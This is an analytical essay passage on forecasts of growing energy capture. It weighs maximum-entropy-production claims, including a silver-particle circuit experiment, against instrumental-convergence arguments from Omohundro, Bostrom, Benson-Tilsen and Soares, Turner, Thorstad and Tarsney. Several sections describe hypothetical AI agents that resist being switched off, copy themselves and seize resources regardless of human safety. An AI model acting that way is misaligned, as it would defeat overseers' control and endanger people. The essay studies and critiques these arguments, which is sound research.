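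The argument also conflates capturing free energy with turning it into entropy. A civilisation that stored its star's hydrogen would capture more free energy while producing less entropy. If the universe did favour rapid dissipation, such a civilisation would slow it down.

Claims about "the universe" go beyond England's results, which concern a system in contact with a heat bath. Dissipative adaptation also requires an outside force that does work on the system. A dish of bacteria in a warm bath meets these conditions if someone shakes it regularly, and so does Earth, which receives sunlight and radiates into cold space. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the universe as a whole does not, since nothing known supplies it with fresh free energy from outside. The essay finds no error in England's derivation, but argues that the result predicts very little about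 large systems unless one already knows them in detail.

One of its examples is a tree and the soil around its roots, enclosed by an invisible wall that lets through only light and heat. Without the tree, the same sunlight would warm the soil and produce about as much entropy. Another is Mercury, which is smaller than Earth but so close to the Sun that it receives roughly the same total sunlight. It has no life, yet it dissipates about as much energy as Earth. These comparisons aren't exact, because a forest is darker than sand and absorbs more light, but life has only a modest effect on a planet's total dissipation.

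If dissipation did determine the future, black holes would be a more likely outcome than Dyson spheres, bacteria or people. Black holes already hold far more entropy than all the stars and gas in the observable universe. Dropping a kilogram of matter into a black hole of the Sun's mass produces roughly 10²⁰ times as much entropy as turning that kilogram into bacteria, based on the standard formula for black hole entropy and England's figures for *E. coli*.

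Steps 4 and 5 may well be right even if step 2 is wrong. Intelligence helps living things find resources, and companies compete for them. But in that case, competition and usefulness explain the growth in energy capture, and thermodynamics adds nothing to the forecast.

### Maximum entropy production in two versions

Some physicists have proposed a new law, the maximum entropy production principle, which holds that an open system with enough freedom to rearrange itself will settle into the steady state that produces entropy fastest, given its constraints. This doesn't follow from the second law, which a slower rate would also satisfy.

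The climate scientist Garth Paltridge gave the principle its best-known success in the 1970s. Winds and ocean currents carry heat from the tropics towards the poles. This transport would produce no entropy if they carried no heat, or if they carried so much that the whole planet reached one temperature, because heat produces entropy only when it moves from a warmer place to a colder one. Entropy production is greatest somewhere between those extremes, and Paltridge found that a calculation based on this maximum gave roughly Earth's actual temperatures. Others have done similar calculations for Mars and for Saturn's moon Titan.

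Rod Swenson proposed a different version in 1989, the law of maximum entropy production. Under this law, a system at every moment takes whichever available path or combination of paths uses up free energy fastest under the constraints. Because the law applies to each step rather than to the final state, a system that obeyed it could end in a state that produces less entropy than another it might have reached, just as a walker who always takes the steepest step upwards may finish on a small hill next to a mountain. Alfred Lotka's older maximum power principle is related, but it concerns natural selection.

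Both versions face counterexamples, including a very simple one with two resistors. When a steady current of 1 amp flows through a 1-ohm and a 2-ohm resistor side by side, two-thirds of it goes through the first and one-third through the second, and together they give off 0.67 watts of heat. Any other split would give off more, up to 2 watts if all the current went through the 2-ohm resistor, so the current divides in the way that produces the least entropy.

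A defender can correctly answer that the other divisions were never available because they break Kirchhoff's laws, the basic rules for circuits. But once those laws count among the constraints, only one division is possible. It is the maximum only because there are no others to compare it with, so the prediction comes entirely from Kirchhoff's laws.

The published dispute has followed similar lines for decades. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* cites attempts to refute the principle by Andresen, Zimmermann and Ross in 1984, by Ross, Corlan and Müller in 2012, and by Polettini in 2013. Defenders, among them Martyushev and Seleznev in 2014, have replied that the principle doesn't apply under the conditions in the counterexamples. The dispute is hard to settle because supporters disagree on what the principle is. Some mean the entropy produced inside the system,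 while others mean the total including its energy supply, so a counterexample to one version may not refute another.

### Silver particles in alcohol

Albert Han, Jiri Kataman-Kustwan and Alexey Bezryadin, physicists at the University of Illinois, designed an experiment to avoid this vagueness. In *Competition for Survival* they report passing current through about 10 millilitres of isopropanol, an alcohol, with silver particles floating in it. Some samples contained wires a tenth of a micrometre thick, and others contained flakes up to about 20 micrometres across. The current ran between two steel needles placed 6 millimetres apart in the liquid, and a resistor in series with the sample limited the current.

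At first the particles are scattered and almost no current flows. The voltage between the needles polarises them, giving each a positive and a negative end, and they begin to link up. When a chain finally bridges the gap, the resistance of the sample collapses within about a millisecond. From then on, heat appears throughout the circuit at a rate

P = V² / (Rₛ + Rₓ)

where V is the supply voltage, Rₛ the series resistor and Rₓ the resistance of the sample. Dividing P by the temperature gives the entropy production. The highest possible value, V²/Rₛ, would need a sample with no resistance at all. Han and colleagues could calculate it before switching on the current, which they rightly regard as the strength of their design.

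In 21 runs with a single sample of flakes, the final current averaged 96.6 per cent of the calculated maximum. Because the voltage is fixed, total entropy production reached the same percentage of its maximum. By then the resistor produced most of the heat and the chain very little. The chain's own entropy production had peaked when its resistance equalled the resistor's, and then fallen.

The team then connected two matching samples side by side to the same limited supply. In 14 of 15 runs, only one finished with a working chain, and the current through the other dropped almost to zero. Chance differences in how the flakes lay seem to have determined which one. In one run, the leading sample's chain broke after about 140 seconds and the other sample took over. Both formed lasting chains only at 300 volts, the highest voltage tried, where they shared the current 54 to 44. Final current across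 the 15 runs averaged 97.6 per cent of the maximum.

Han and colleagues interpret this as path selection. They acknowledge that it fits badly with the steady-state version of the principle, under which two working chains should be better than one because together they could carry more current.

### Whether the experiment needs a new law

Ordinary circuit theory explains the result without any law of maximum entropy production. A current at 96.6 per cent of the maximum means that the chain's resistance was about 3.5 per cent of the resistor's. Any good conductor would do at least as well. A copper wire between the needles would carry more than 99.9 per cent of the maximum current, with no process of selection involved.

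Only one sample forms a chain because samples connected side by side always have the same voltage across them, and once one forms a chain, nearly all the voltage drops across the resistor. Judging by the table of results, between 0.3 and 6.6 volts remained across the chain in the 21 single-sample runs, out of a supply of 45 to 100. The flakes formed chains only when the supply was about 40 volts or more, so a second sample left with a few volts has almost no chance of forming one. With the silver wires, halving the voltage made the wait for a chain about a hundred times longer.

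Han and colleagues give this same account of the voltage and present it as the mechanism behind the law. But if the mechanism predicts a single winner on its own, the result isn't separate evidence for the law. The team made the two samples as alike as they could, so they had no independent way to tell beforehand which was the more efficient path and identified it by seeing which sample won.

A better test would pair a sample that forms a chain quickly with one that forms a better-conducting chain slowly. The circuit account predicts that the quick sample will prevail, because it removes the voltage before the other can form its chain. The steady-state principle predicts that the better conductor will prevail. Swenson's law makes the same prediction as the circuit account, because the quick sample dissipates energy faster at first, so even this test couldn't show that the law adds anything.

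Suppose the power supply held the current constant instead of the voltage. The particles should still link up, since the high resistance at the start would put a high voltage across them. But the heat released in the sample would be I²Rₓ, which falls as the chain forms, so the same silver chain would lower the sample's entropy production. Defenders could reply that the heat released inside the supply must be included, and Han and colleagues do insist that any such principle should specify which system's entropy it concerns. But the total would then depend on the supply's design, even though the particles would link up in the same way whatever the total was.

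The averages also leave out some of the attempts. The table for single samples lists runs in which a chain formed, but in other samples the particles sank to the bottom before forming one, and entropy production stayed far below the calculated maximum. Han and colleagues conclude that the principle is probabilistic and that the driving force must be strong enough to overcome gravity and random motion. Both conclusions are reasonable, but they mean that the 96.6 per cent describes how well chains conduct once they form, not how reliably matter reaches the maximum.

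They also suggest that competition brought the system slightly closer to the maximum. But the difference between 96.6 and 97.6 per cent is within the scatter of the results, as they say, and the runs with two samples went up to higher voltages. At 80 volts with the same resistor, runs with one sample and runs with two both average about 98 per cent.

### From silver chains to the Kardashev scale

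*Competition for Survival* uses the law to make the boldest version of the energy-capture forecast. It describes civilisations, with their technology, as the most sophisticated dissipative structures known, and calls their climb up the Kardashev scale "not optional or cultural". It forecasts that humanity's energy capture will match the sunlight reaching Earth in about 2600, the output of the Sun in about 4100 and that of the galaxy in about 5600.

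Han and colleagues got these dates by fitting an exponential curve to roughly two centuries of energy use and extending it at the growth rate they found, 1.5 per cent a year. The calculation uses neither entropy nor the results with silver. The same method puts Type II near 3550 if growth is 2.01 per cent, the rate Gurovich found for 1965 to 2024. A straight line fits those years equally well, and on that line humanity never reaches Type II. The law of maximum entropy production, as it stands, does not fix a rate of growth, so it is compatible with all of these curves.

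The text of the paper contains a second timetable, which conflicts with the graph. According to the text, humanity, if it survives its present difficulties, will "inevitably" reach Type I within 200 to 500 years and Type II 3,000 to 10,000 years after that. The graph puts Type I at 2600, which is more than 500 years away, and Type II only 1,500 years later. Han and colleagues call the graph's dates probable rather than definite. They also note that the curve ignores relativity, so their date for the galaxy has the same problem with distance as Kardashev's.

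The laboratory test was credible because the circuit's supply and resistor set a maximum that the team could calculate in advance. The forecast has no comparable maximum. Han and colleagues say that a civilisation's constraints are not rigid, because life can spread to new planets and stars. Yet they had warned that the principle becomes circular if one works out the constraints from the outcome. Without a separate account of what limits a civilisation and when those limits will give way, "maximum under the constraints" could describe a village with a watermill as well as a Dyson sphere.

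They speculate that civilisations beyond Type II will use computers that generate almost no heat, and so will be hard to detect, while still producing entropy at the greatest possible rate. A civilisation in a steady state can't do both, since one that captures a star's output and produces as much entropy as it can should glow brightly in the infrared. If astronomers may count both a glowing star and a dark one as confirmation, the law excludes neither, and looking for Dyson spheres can't test it.

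The same problem arises with decisions. Suppose a civilisation could enclose its star but chose not to. A defender of the law could treat that choice as one more constraint and say that the civilisation still produced entropy as fast as its constraints allowed. That would save the law, but the forecast would still have failed because of what the civilisation wanted.

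## How resource acquisition as a means leads to growing energy capture

On the instrumental explanation, a civilisation would build a Dyson sphere to get energy for some other goal, much as a cold person lights coal that would otherwise sit unburned in the cellar. This supports a forecast about civilisations in general only if the reason holds for agents with very different goals.

### Energy as an all-purpose resource

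The argument usually starts from a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2008) argues that unless its designers take special care, such a robot will resist attempts to turn it off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. It would pursue these goals because they help it play chess, even though nobody gave them to it. The claim about resources rests on two premises. The first is that all computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy. The second is, in a sentence that Arbital quotes, "Almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources."

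Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better, you should try to get more resources. He thinks the same holds for anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies and insect hives. But the conclusion follows only for goals that more resources would serve, and he allows for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, for which it fails.

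Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, predicted that even a chess machine would want fusion reactors, and a spaceship too, especially if it planned far ahead, because most resources are in space. More energy would run more computers, which could examine more positions before each move. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that an agent has reason to acquire resources early, because it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them.

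These predictions concern agents that Omohundro describes as "devices for converting resources into expected utility". An agent's utility function scores each possible outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average of those scores, weighted by how likely the action makes each outcome. He expects advanced machines to maximise expected utility because agents that don't will waste resources. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley could drive round all three for ever, burning fuel and ending up no better off. Evolution removes such flaws only in situations that animals have met, and he recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. A machine able to rewrite itself could look for its flaws in advance.

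Bostrom is less sure that an agent would bother to make its preferences consistent. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anyone who could exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and it saves the effort of removing them. The argument also needs a premise about goals as well as one about rationality, because an agent whose only wish is never to build anything can have perfectly consistent preferences and no use for a fusion reactor.

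The philosopher Clément Vidal (2011) takes the same idea further in *Black Holes*. He writes that because energy is "all-purpose", we can see that the upward trend is robust without understanding how or why people use energy. He then repeats Kardashev's date for Type II, the year 5164. Because energy is all-purpose, total use need not fall when one use declines, since the same power can go to another. But this doesn't show that total use will keep growing. Money is all-purpose too, which is why nearly everyone wants some, but we can't predict future incomes from that.

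Vidal gives two reasons why a civilisation might harness its star. One is to meet growing demand for energy, for which the Sun is the obvious supply because it holds 99.8 per cent of the solar system's mass. The other is to prevent the Sun from swelling into a red giant, which it will otherwise begin to do in about five billion years. The second reason doesn't require any growth in power use. A civilisation that removed the Sun's hydrogen and fused it slowly could sustain humanity's present power use of 19 terawatts for about 10²⁴ years.

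### Expansion without rivals

People gather far more than they need partly to gain status, mates and influence over other people. Bostrom considers the suggestion that a superintelligence with no society around it would therefore stop at a modest level, perhaps with enough computers to run its mind and a virtual world. He thinks this is a mistake. His argument concerns a singleton, an agent that faces no serious rival, and it comes down to five steps:

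1. The agent has a final goal that it could achieve at least slightly better, or more surely, with more resources.
2. With mature technology, it can turn basic resources such as space, matter and free energy into almost anything that serves that goal.
3. Once it can build a spacecraft that copies itself from the materials it finds, it can acquire further resources at very little further cost.
4. Expansion is therefore worthwhile even if each addition helps only a little.
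5. So a singleton with any of an extremely wide range of final goals would go on acquiring resources until it could reach no more.

Step 2 depends on technology because a resource's value depends on what its owner can do with it. Crude oil was of little use to people without engines. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence could use extra resources to think faster or for longer, to create more lives (physical or simulated), or to build backups and defences. Any of these projects could easily use more than one planet's resources.

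The spacecraft in step 3 is a von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. Nobody has built one, but a rough calculation shows why it would let an agent expand using few of its own resources. A one-tonne probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy, as much as the world now uses in four minutes. A star like the Sun emits more than 80 billion times that amount every second. If the number of probes doubled at each stop, it would pass 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in the Milky Way, after 37 doublings. The agent would have to build and launch only the first. These figures leave out the resources needed to design the probe, the losses in its engine and the energy it needs to slow down, but they leave ample room for all three.

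Distant resources take longer to reach, and an agent may value future resources less than present ones. Bostrom argues that this need never stop expansion. An agent that discounts what a probe will gain in 100 million years also discounts the resources used to launch it, by the same factor. The delay between launch and arrival still reduces the value of the gain. A probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take more than 400 years to reach the nearest star, and an agent that discounted at 5 per cent a year would value a joule there at about a billionth of a joule today. Even then, one second of the star's output would be worth about 100 times the energy of the launch, provided the agent valued every joule equally.

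Step 4 is the most surprising, and Bostrom tests it on an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. Such an agent could still use distant stars to power computers that worked out how best to arrange the planet, and to build ever stronger defences around it. He argues much the same about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. The benefit of each addition would fall steeply, but so would the effort it took. The step therefore depends on each addition having almost no downside, in energy or anything else. An agent that feared its probes might malfunction and turn on it would have to weigh that risk against a very small gain.

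Energy capture from this kind of expansion would soon grow more slowly than Kardashev's exponential. Bostrom describes a sphere of settled space that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries everything else out of reach. If stars were evenly spread, the power available within the sphere would rise with the cube of the time since launch. It would increase eightfold between years 1,000 and 2,000, but by only 0.3 per cent in the thousand years after year one million.

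### A collector that pays for itself

The same reasoning applies to ordinary technology on a small scale. Suppose an agent has 100 units of energy. It can spend 60 of them on a collector, which returns 200 units after ten years. If it builds the collector, it has 100 − 60 + 200 = 240 units to spend in all, instead of 100.

| What the agent wants | Without the collector | With the collector | Does it build? |
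|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips, at one unit each | 100 paperclips | 240 paperclips | Yes |
| Digits of pi, at a million per unit | 100 million digits | 240 million digits | Yes |
| A button kept pressed, with a guard that uses one unit a year | 100 years | 240 years | Yes |
| Paperclips, but also an untouched site, which it values as much as 200 paperclips | Worth 300 paperclips | Worth 240 paperclips | No |
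| As many paperclips as possible within five years | 100 paperclips | 40 paperclips | No |

The first three agents have almost nothing in common except that each can do more with 240 units than with 100. None of them values the collector itself. The fourth would build the collector if it valued the site at less than the 140 paperclips the collector adds. The fifth can use energy as well as the others can, but the return comes too late. Timing matters for the guard too. Building the collector leaves it 40 units, enough to keep the button pressed for 40 years, so it would fail if the return took 50 years instead of ten.

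Energy capture starts to grow when there are more sites. With 240 units, the paperclip maker can build four more collectors, which return 800. With 800 it can build 13, and ten years later it has 2,620. Its supply more than triples every decade, growing by about 13 per cent a year. The agent that wants digits of pi would do the same, and both would put off their final goals until the sites ran out or another round of building would return its energy too late. The growth rate depends on how much energy a collector takes to build, how much it returns and how long the return takes. The final goal matters only to the extent that the agent needs energy in the meantime, as the guard does.

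Human energy use has grown far more slowly, at about 2 per cent a year, but people spend most of the energy they capture on things other than capturing more. Real sites also differ, and an agent would normally use the best ones first, so later collectors would return less and growth would slow before the sites ran out.

Better technology can make the collector more valuable. If the paperclip maker learns to make two paperclips from each unit, the collector becomes worth 280 extra paperclips instead of 140. An agent that always wants more would therefore improve both its methods and its supply. Omohundro expects agents to do this, since an improvement takes resources only once but helps for as long as the agent lasts. They would divide their resources so that a little more of each contributed equally to the goal; for example, a paperclip maker with plenty of energy and no iron would look for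 iron.

Vidal observes that human civilisation has become more efficient while using more energy, and he thinks that efficiency constrains a civilisation mainly when energy is scarce. Haqq-Misra and colleagues think a technology such as general artificial intelligence could instead raise efficiency so quickly that a civilisation can keep developing without an exponentially growing energy supply. That would happen if it wanted a fixed amount of something, or if its wants grew more slowly than its efficiency.

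### The model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turn this reasoning into a mathematical model. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI. They admit that the theorems aren't difficult and may seem trivial to anyone already persuaded. The model is meant to state the assumptions exactly, so that people who doubt the conclusion can point to the assumption they reject.

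The model divides the universe into n regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are possible only with certain resources, and an action can use resources up or produce new ones. "Resources" can mean energy or matter, but also a technology or the means of reaching another region. What the agent cares about is the final state of the universe, which it scores region by region:

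U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i and Uᵢ is the value that the agent places on it. The agent then follows whichever feasible plan gives the highest total. The results use four further terms, which the collector can illustrate:

| Term | Meaning | In the collector example |
|---|---|---|
| Null action | An action that produces no new resources | Leaving the site alone |
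| Indifference | Uᵢ is the same whatever state region i is in | The paperclip maker doesn't care what stands on the site |
| Cheap lunch | A series of actions in one region that never reduces the agent's resources and at some point adds to them | Putting in 60 units and getting back 200 |
| Compatibility | The cheap lunch uses only what the agent's plans for other regions leave spare | Using the 60 units before the agent needs them for paperclips |

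Their lemma starts from a plan that leaves some region alone. If a compatible cheap lunch exists there, the agent can add it to the plan and still do everything else it planned, because its resources never fall below what they would have been. If the agent is also indifferent to the region, the new plan scores the same as the old one. It follows (their first theorem) that if a compatible cheap lunch exists for some optimal plan, at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.

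That shows only that the agent might take them, since a tie gives it no reason to build anything. The second theorem, which is the main one, breaks the tie by also requiring that the resources be useful. Let u be the best score the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking anything from region i. Suppose a cheap lunch in region i would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that scores more than u. Then every optimal plan takes resources from region i. This is because the region contributes the same amount, uᵢ, whatever happens there, so a plan that leaves it alone can score at most u + uᵢ, and the plan with the cheap lunch scores more.

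A third theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If Δuᵢ is the most that the region's state could matter to the agent, the result still holds as long as the plan elsewhere scores more than u + Δuᵢ. In the collector example, u is 100 paperclips and the better plan makes 240, so the agent builds on any site whose condition is worth less than 140 paperclips to it.

A collector that uses 60 units now and returns them in ten years is not strictly a cheap lunch, because the definition doesn't allow the agent's resources to fall at any step. Benson-Tilsen and Soares still use solar panels as an illustration, which works if one step of the model is long enough for the panels to return the resources used to build them. Their agent loses nothing by waiting, and in their worked example they lengthen a plan whenever doing so would raise the score. The theorems therefore don't cover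 the agent with a five-year deadline unless someone adds the deadline to the model.

The worked example, the Bit Universe, is a simple world that contains energy. Each region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 gives the agent one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. The agent can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with some regions counting more than others.

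Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region that reads 0110, and the only other region reads 0000. It will burn all four bits of the first region and use the four units of energy to turn the second into 1111. More generally, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all the bits in the neglected region, or all but one. If two were left, the agent could burn one to turn a remaining 0 elsewhere into a 1. If no 0 remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned a bit in a region it cared about, and it would have done better to burn the neglected bits instead.

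An agent that cares about the first region won't preserve 0110 either. It will turn bits there into 1s or burn them for use elsewhere, and at most one 0 will survive. Anyone who liked the original pattern loses it whether or not the agent cares about the region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend this as a warning about people, who might live in a region that a powerful machine doesn't care about.

The paper also uses its model to answer a common objection, which it attributes to the physicist Frank Tipler, that energy is so abundant in space that a powerful agent would have no reason to take ours. A richer supply elsewhere is not enough to protect a region, because the agent can take both. The agent passes over a site only if collecting the energy there would take more resources than it yields. Each square metre of land on Earth, the paper notes, receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day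 and holds about 10⁸ joules in living matter. By the same reasoning, an agent that had enclosed the best star would not stop merely because the others were worse.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that several of their assumptions are unrealistic. Their agent always finds the best plan, stands outside the world it acts on, and deals with rivals only by predicting the results of its actions. Holding resources also carries no penalty. Even if these assumptions were accurate, the theorems would prove only that an agent takes energy when it can do so without loss and when more energy would improve the result by enough. They don't prove that more energy would improve the result for almost every goal, which is the second of Omohundro's original premises. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the use of instrumental convergence to argue that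 advanced AI will seek power.

### What a star's power would buy

The usefulness of a star depends on how much an agent could do with its power. For computing, physics gives a definite answer of a kind. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information at temperature T must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 kelvin, a little above room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule can therefore pay for at most 3.48 × 10²⁰ erasures, according to Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*. Multiplying by 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the output of the Sun, gives about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second.

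That number is an upper bound. Sharma estimates that AI hardware in 2026 performs about 10¹² arithmetic operations per joule in practice. Each operation involves many bits, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but present machines are still very far below the bound. At today's efficiency, the Sun's whole output would support 3.8 × 10³⁸ operations a second, and the agent that wants digits of pi could use all of them.

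The agent could also get more erasures from the same star by working at a lower temperature. At 30 kelvin instead of 300, each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, so the limit rises tenfold. But each square metre of surface then radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the agent would need 10,000 times the area to radiate the same power, using more matter to make up for a limited supply of energy.

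Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which is not quite the same as computing. *Physics of Computation and Information*, an online notebook, asks whether a machine could keep the bits it no longer needs to avoid using the energy required to erase them. Omohundro pointed out in 2007 that a reversible computation, one that could run backwards from its result to its starting point, need not in principle increase entropy. But a machine that keeps every intermediate result will eventually run out of memory, and one that runs its steps in reverse to clear the memory takes longer. Correcting errors also requires erasing information. Reversible computing could therefore greatly reduce the energy an agent needs for a calculation, but would require more time and matter.

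### Why an agent needs no separate drive for energy

Omohundro calls the pursuit of resources a "drive", a word that can suggest something like hunger. Bostrom dislikes that suggestion, remarking that most adults in modern societies have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

Arbital illustrates this with plane tickets. Passengers need a ticket to board an airliner, and they buy one because they expect it to get them where they want to go. It doesn't follow that they enjoy buying tickets or would gladly buy another. A designer building a traveller wouldn't have to include a liking for tickets. Similarly, a machine that chooses whatever plan leads to the most paperclips will gather energy whenever the best plan involves gathering it, even if its goal doesn't include energy.

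Valuing energy for its own sake could even interfere with an agent's goal. As Arbital notes, a paperclip maker that also valued its reserves might hold on to them instead of making paperclips. One that valued only paperclips would use its last joule to make one more, and it wouldn't dismantle a productive factory just to get more raw material. Similarly, a chess program usually protects its pawns because losing them tends to lose games, but it will sacrifice one to reach checkmate.

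Living things can want something both for its own sake and as a means to other goals. According to Arbital, natural selection gave humans curiosity as a desire in its own right, although information is also useful for almost anything else they want. People might likewise come to value growth in energy use for its own sake. The instrumental explanation is compatible with such a desire but doesn't require it.

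An agent that wants energy only as a means has reason to capture it only if no other plan serves its goal better. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but there is no reason to buy it if another airline charges $400. Arbital therefore requires the best plan that includes capturing energy to be better than the best plan that doesn't, not just better than doing nothing. That seems likely for "acquire more energy", which covers a vast number of plans, and much less likely for any particular method, such as building a Dyson sphere. An agent might leave its star alone if it found a source that took fewer resources to tap, such as a spinning black hole.

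### What physics contributes

The instrumental explanation still depends on physics, because agents would have no use for energy as a means if they could act without it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues observe that all living things and complex systems, from cells to cities and spacefaring civilisations, need free energy to function. In *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, Reilly and Lloyd (2025) count free energy among the physical resources that computation requires, along with time, energy and entropy. Omohundro could therefore include free energy in a list that applies to every agent, whatever its goal and however it works.

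Physical law sets the minimum energy that an action requires. Landauer's limit, for example, is the least energy an agent must use per bit it erases, whether it erases one bit or 10⁴⁷ a second. How many bits it erases depends on what it is trying to do. The instrumental explanation therefore doesn't assume that matter itself tends towards energy capture. A civilisation that already had everything it wanted would still need free energy to keep running, but it would have no use for a second star unless it was saving the fuel for later.

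## Which goals call for more energy, and how much

If energy is useful for almost any final goal, it may seem to follow that almost any capable agent would end up capturing a star. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that similar reasoning about power runs together three claims. Adapted to energy, they are:

1. More energy would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
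2. A wide range of agents would try to get more energy.
3. A wide range of agents would go on getting more without limit, past the supply of a planet and then of a star.

A forecast of stellar-scale capture requires claim 3. In stating instrumental convergence, Bostrom asserts the equivalent of claim 1 and infers the equivalent of claim 2 from it. Thorstad thinks this inference is weak because agents usually want several things at once. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Claim 2 also does not imply claim 3. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, for example, but very few people who want a salary also want to rule the world.

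Thorstad's own version of claim 3 concerns agents that permanently disempower humanity, which would require them to override any concern they had for people. Capturing starlight might not require this, because an agent with ordinary scruples could enclose a star without robbing anyone if nobody lived near it or used its light. The bank example is therefore a weaker objection to the energy-capture forecast than to Thorstad's version of the claim. But the forecast still depends on agents having a reason to want so much energy.

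### What holds for most reward functions

Alexander Turner and four colleagues tried to make "almost any goal" precise in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent tries to collect the largest total, with later rewards counting for less. Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have.

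They prove two main theorems. First, if one state leads to every future that another leads to, possibly after relabelling the states, then it gives at least as much power as the other on most reward functions. Second, if an agent has to choose between two regions related in this way, and can't reach them by any other route, entering the larger one is optimal at least as often as entering the smaller one. To determine what holds for "most" reward functions, they take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions favour each choice.

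Suppose, for example, that an agent can live on its planet's energy supply, which allows one lasting arrangement of its world, or capture its star's energy, which allows three others. The agent is patient and cares only about which arrangement it ends up with. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four arrangements. In 18 of them, the best arrangement needs the star's energy, so capturing it is optimal for three-quarters of these reward functions.

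Turner and colleagues apply their theorems mainly to machines that someone might switch off. A machine that is off stays in one state forever, so most reward functions favour staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorems don't prove this.

Thorstad gives three reasons why the results fall short of claim 3. First, keeping options open is not the same as taking as many resources as possible. Second, an agent can value open options without valuing them above everything else. Third, power in this model is only the ability to do well by one's own goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too. The energy example has the same gap between options and resources, because it assumes that a star makes three more arrangements possible. Whether it does depends on technology and on what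 the agent can do without the star.

His next objection involves an imaginary region called Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it only does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would choose to enter it over everything else in the model. Perhaps they really would, but then there would be an easy way to make them harmless. Or perhaps they would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally, in which case we could infer little about what an agent will do from the number of states.

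One could recount the star example in the same way. If we divide the planet-bound arrangement into ten, according to what grows in the garden, ten of the resulting thirteen arrangements don't need the star. A defender has a better answer here than for Dreamland, because an agent with a star's power can usually still choose what to grow. That turns its three arrangements into thirty and restores the three-quarters majority. But the majority then depends on the claim that having more energy rarely prevents an agent from doing what it could do with less, and the counting adds little to that claim.

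Thorstad's last objection matters most for a forecast. To predict what agents will do, one needs to know how they come to have their goals, and Turner and colleagues' model leaves that out. Thorstad imagines choosing whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values the outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If those four numbers are shuffled, some crime comes out best in 18 of 24 cases, the same proportion that favoured the star. That doesn't mean he was lucky not to become a criminal, because his values came from his genes, upbringing and experience, a process nothing like a shuffle.

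### When more power is attractive whatever the goal

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence and looks for a version that assumes less. He considers a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but whose final goals are almost entirely unknown. No outcome is more likely than any other to be its favourite. No pattern of preferences has zero chance, except that the agent is not indifferent to everything. Tarsney then offers this agent a choice between two positions, A and B, each of which allows it to bring about certain outcomes with certain probabilities. He distinguishes three strengths of convergence:

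| Convergence | How the random agent chooses | A kind of advantage that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | It is at least as likely to choose A as B | After swapping some outcomes for others, A allows everything B does |
| Strict | It is more likely to choose A than B | A allows everything B does, and something more |
| Absolute | It chooses A with probability 1 | Whatever odds B allows, A allows those odds and a small shift from them in any direction |

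Tarsney suggests that energy, like money and computing power, might give the last kind of advantage. If so, a random agent would almost certainly choose more energy over less, and would accept at least a small risk to get it. But he calls this link tenuous, because we have to idealise a good deal to suppose that a resource helps with every possible end.

Capturing a star rules out at least the outcome in which nobody ever touches it. The ability to capture a star comes closer to what Tarsney's definition requires, because an agent with that ability can still leave the star alone. So the argument better supports a forecast that advanced agents will learn how to build Dyson spheres than a forecast that they will build them, and knowing how to build them would not move a civilisation up the Kardashev scale.

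Many choices also fall outside the table. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can cover every pair and still predict, at least weakly, what a random agent will choose. His proof uses a choice between two positions, illustrated here with four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of one-third each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to one-half, leaving one-sixth for each of the rest.

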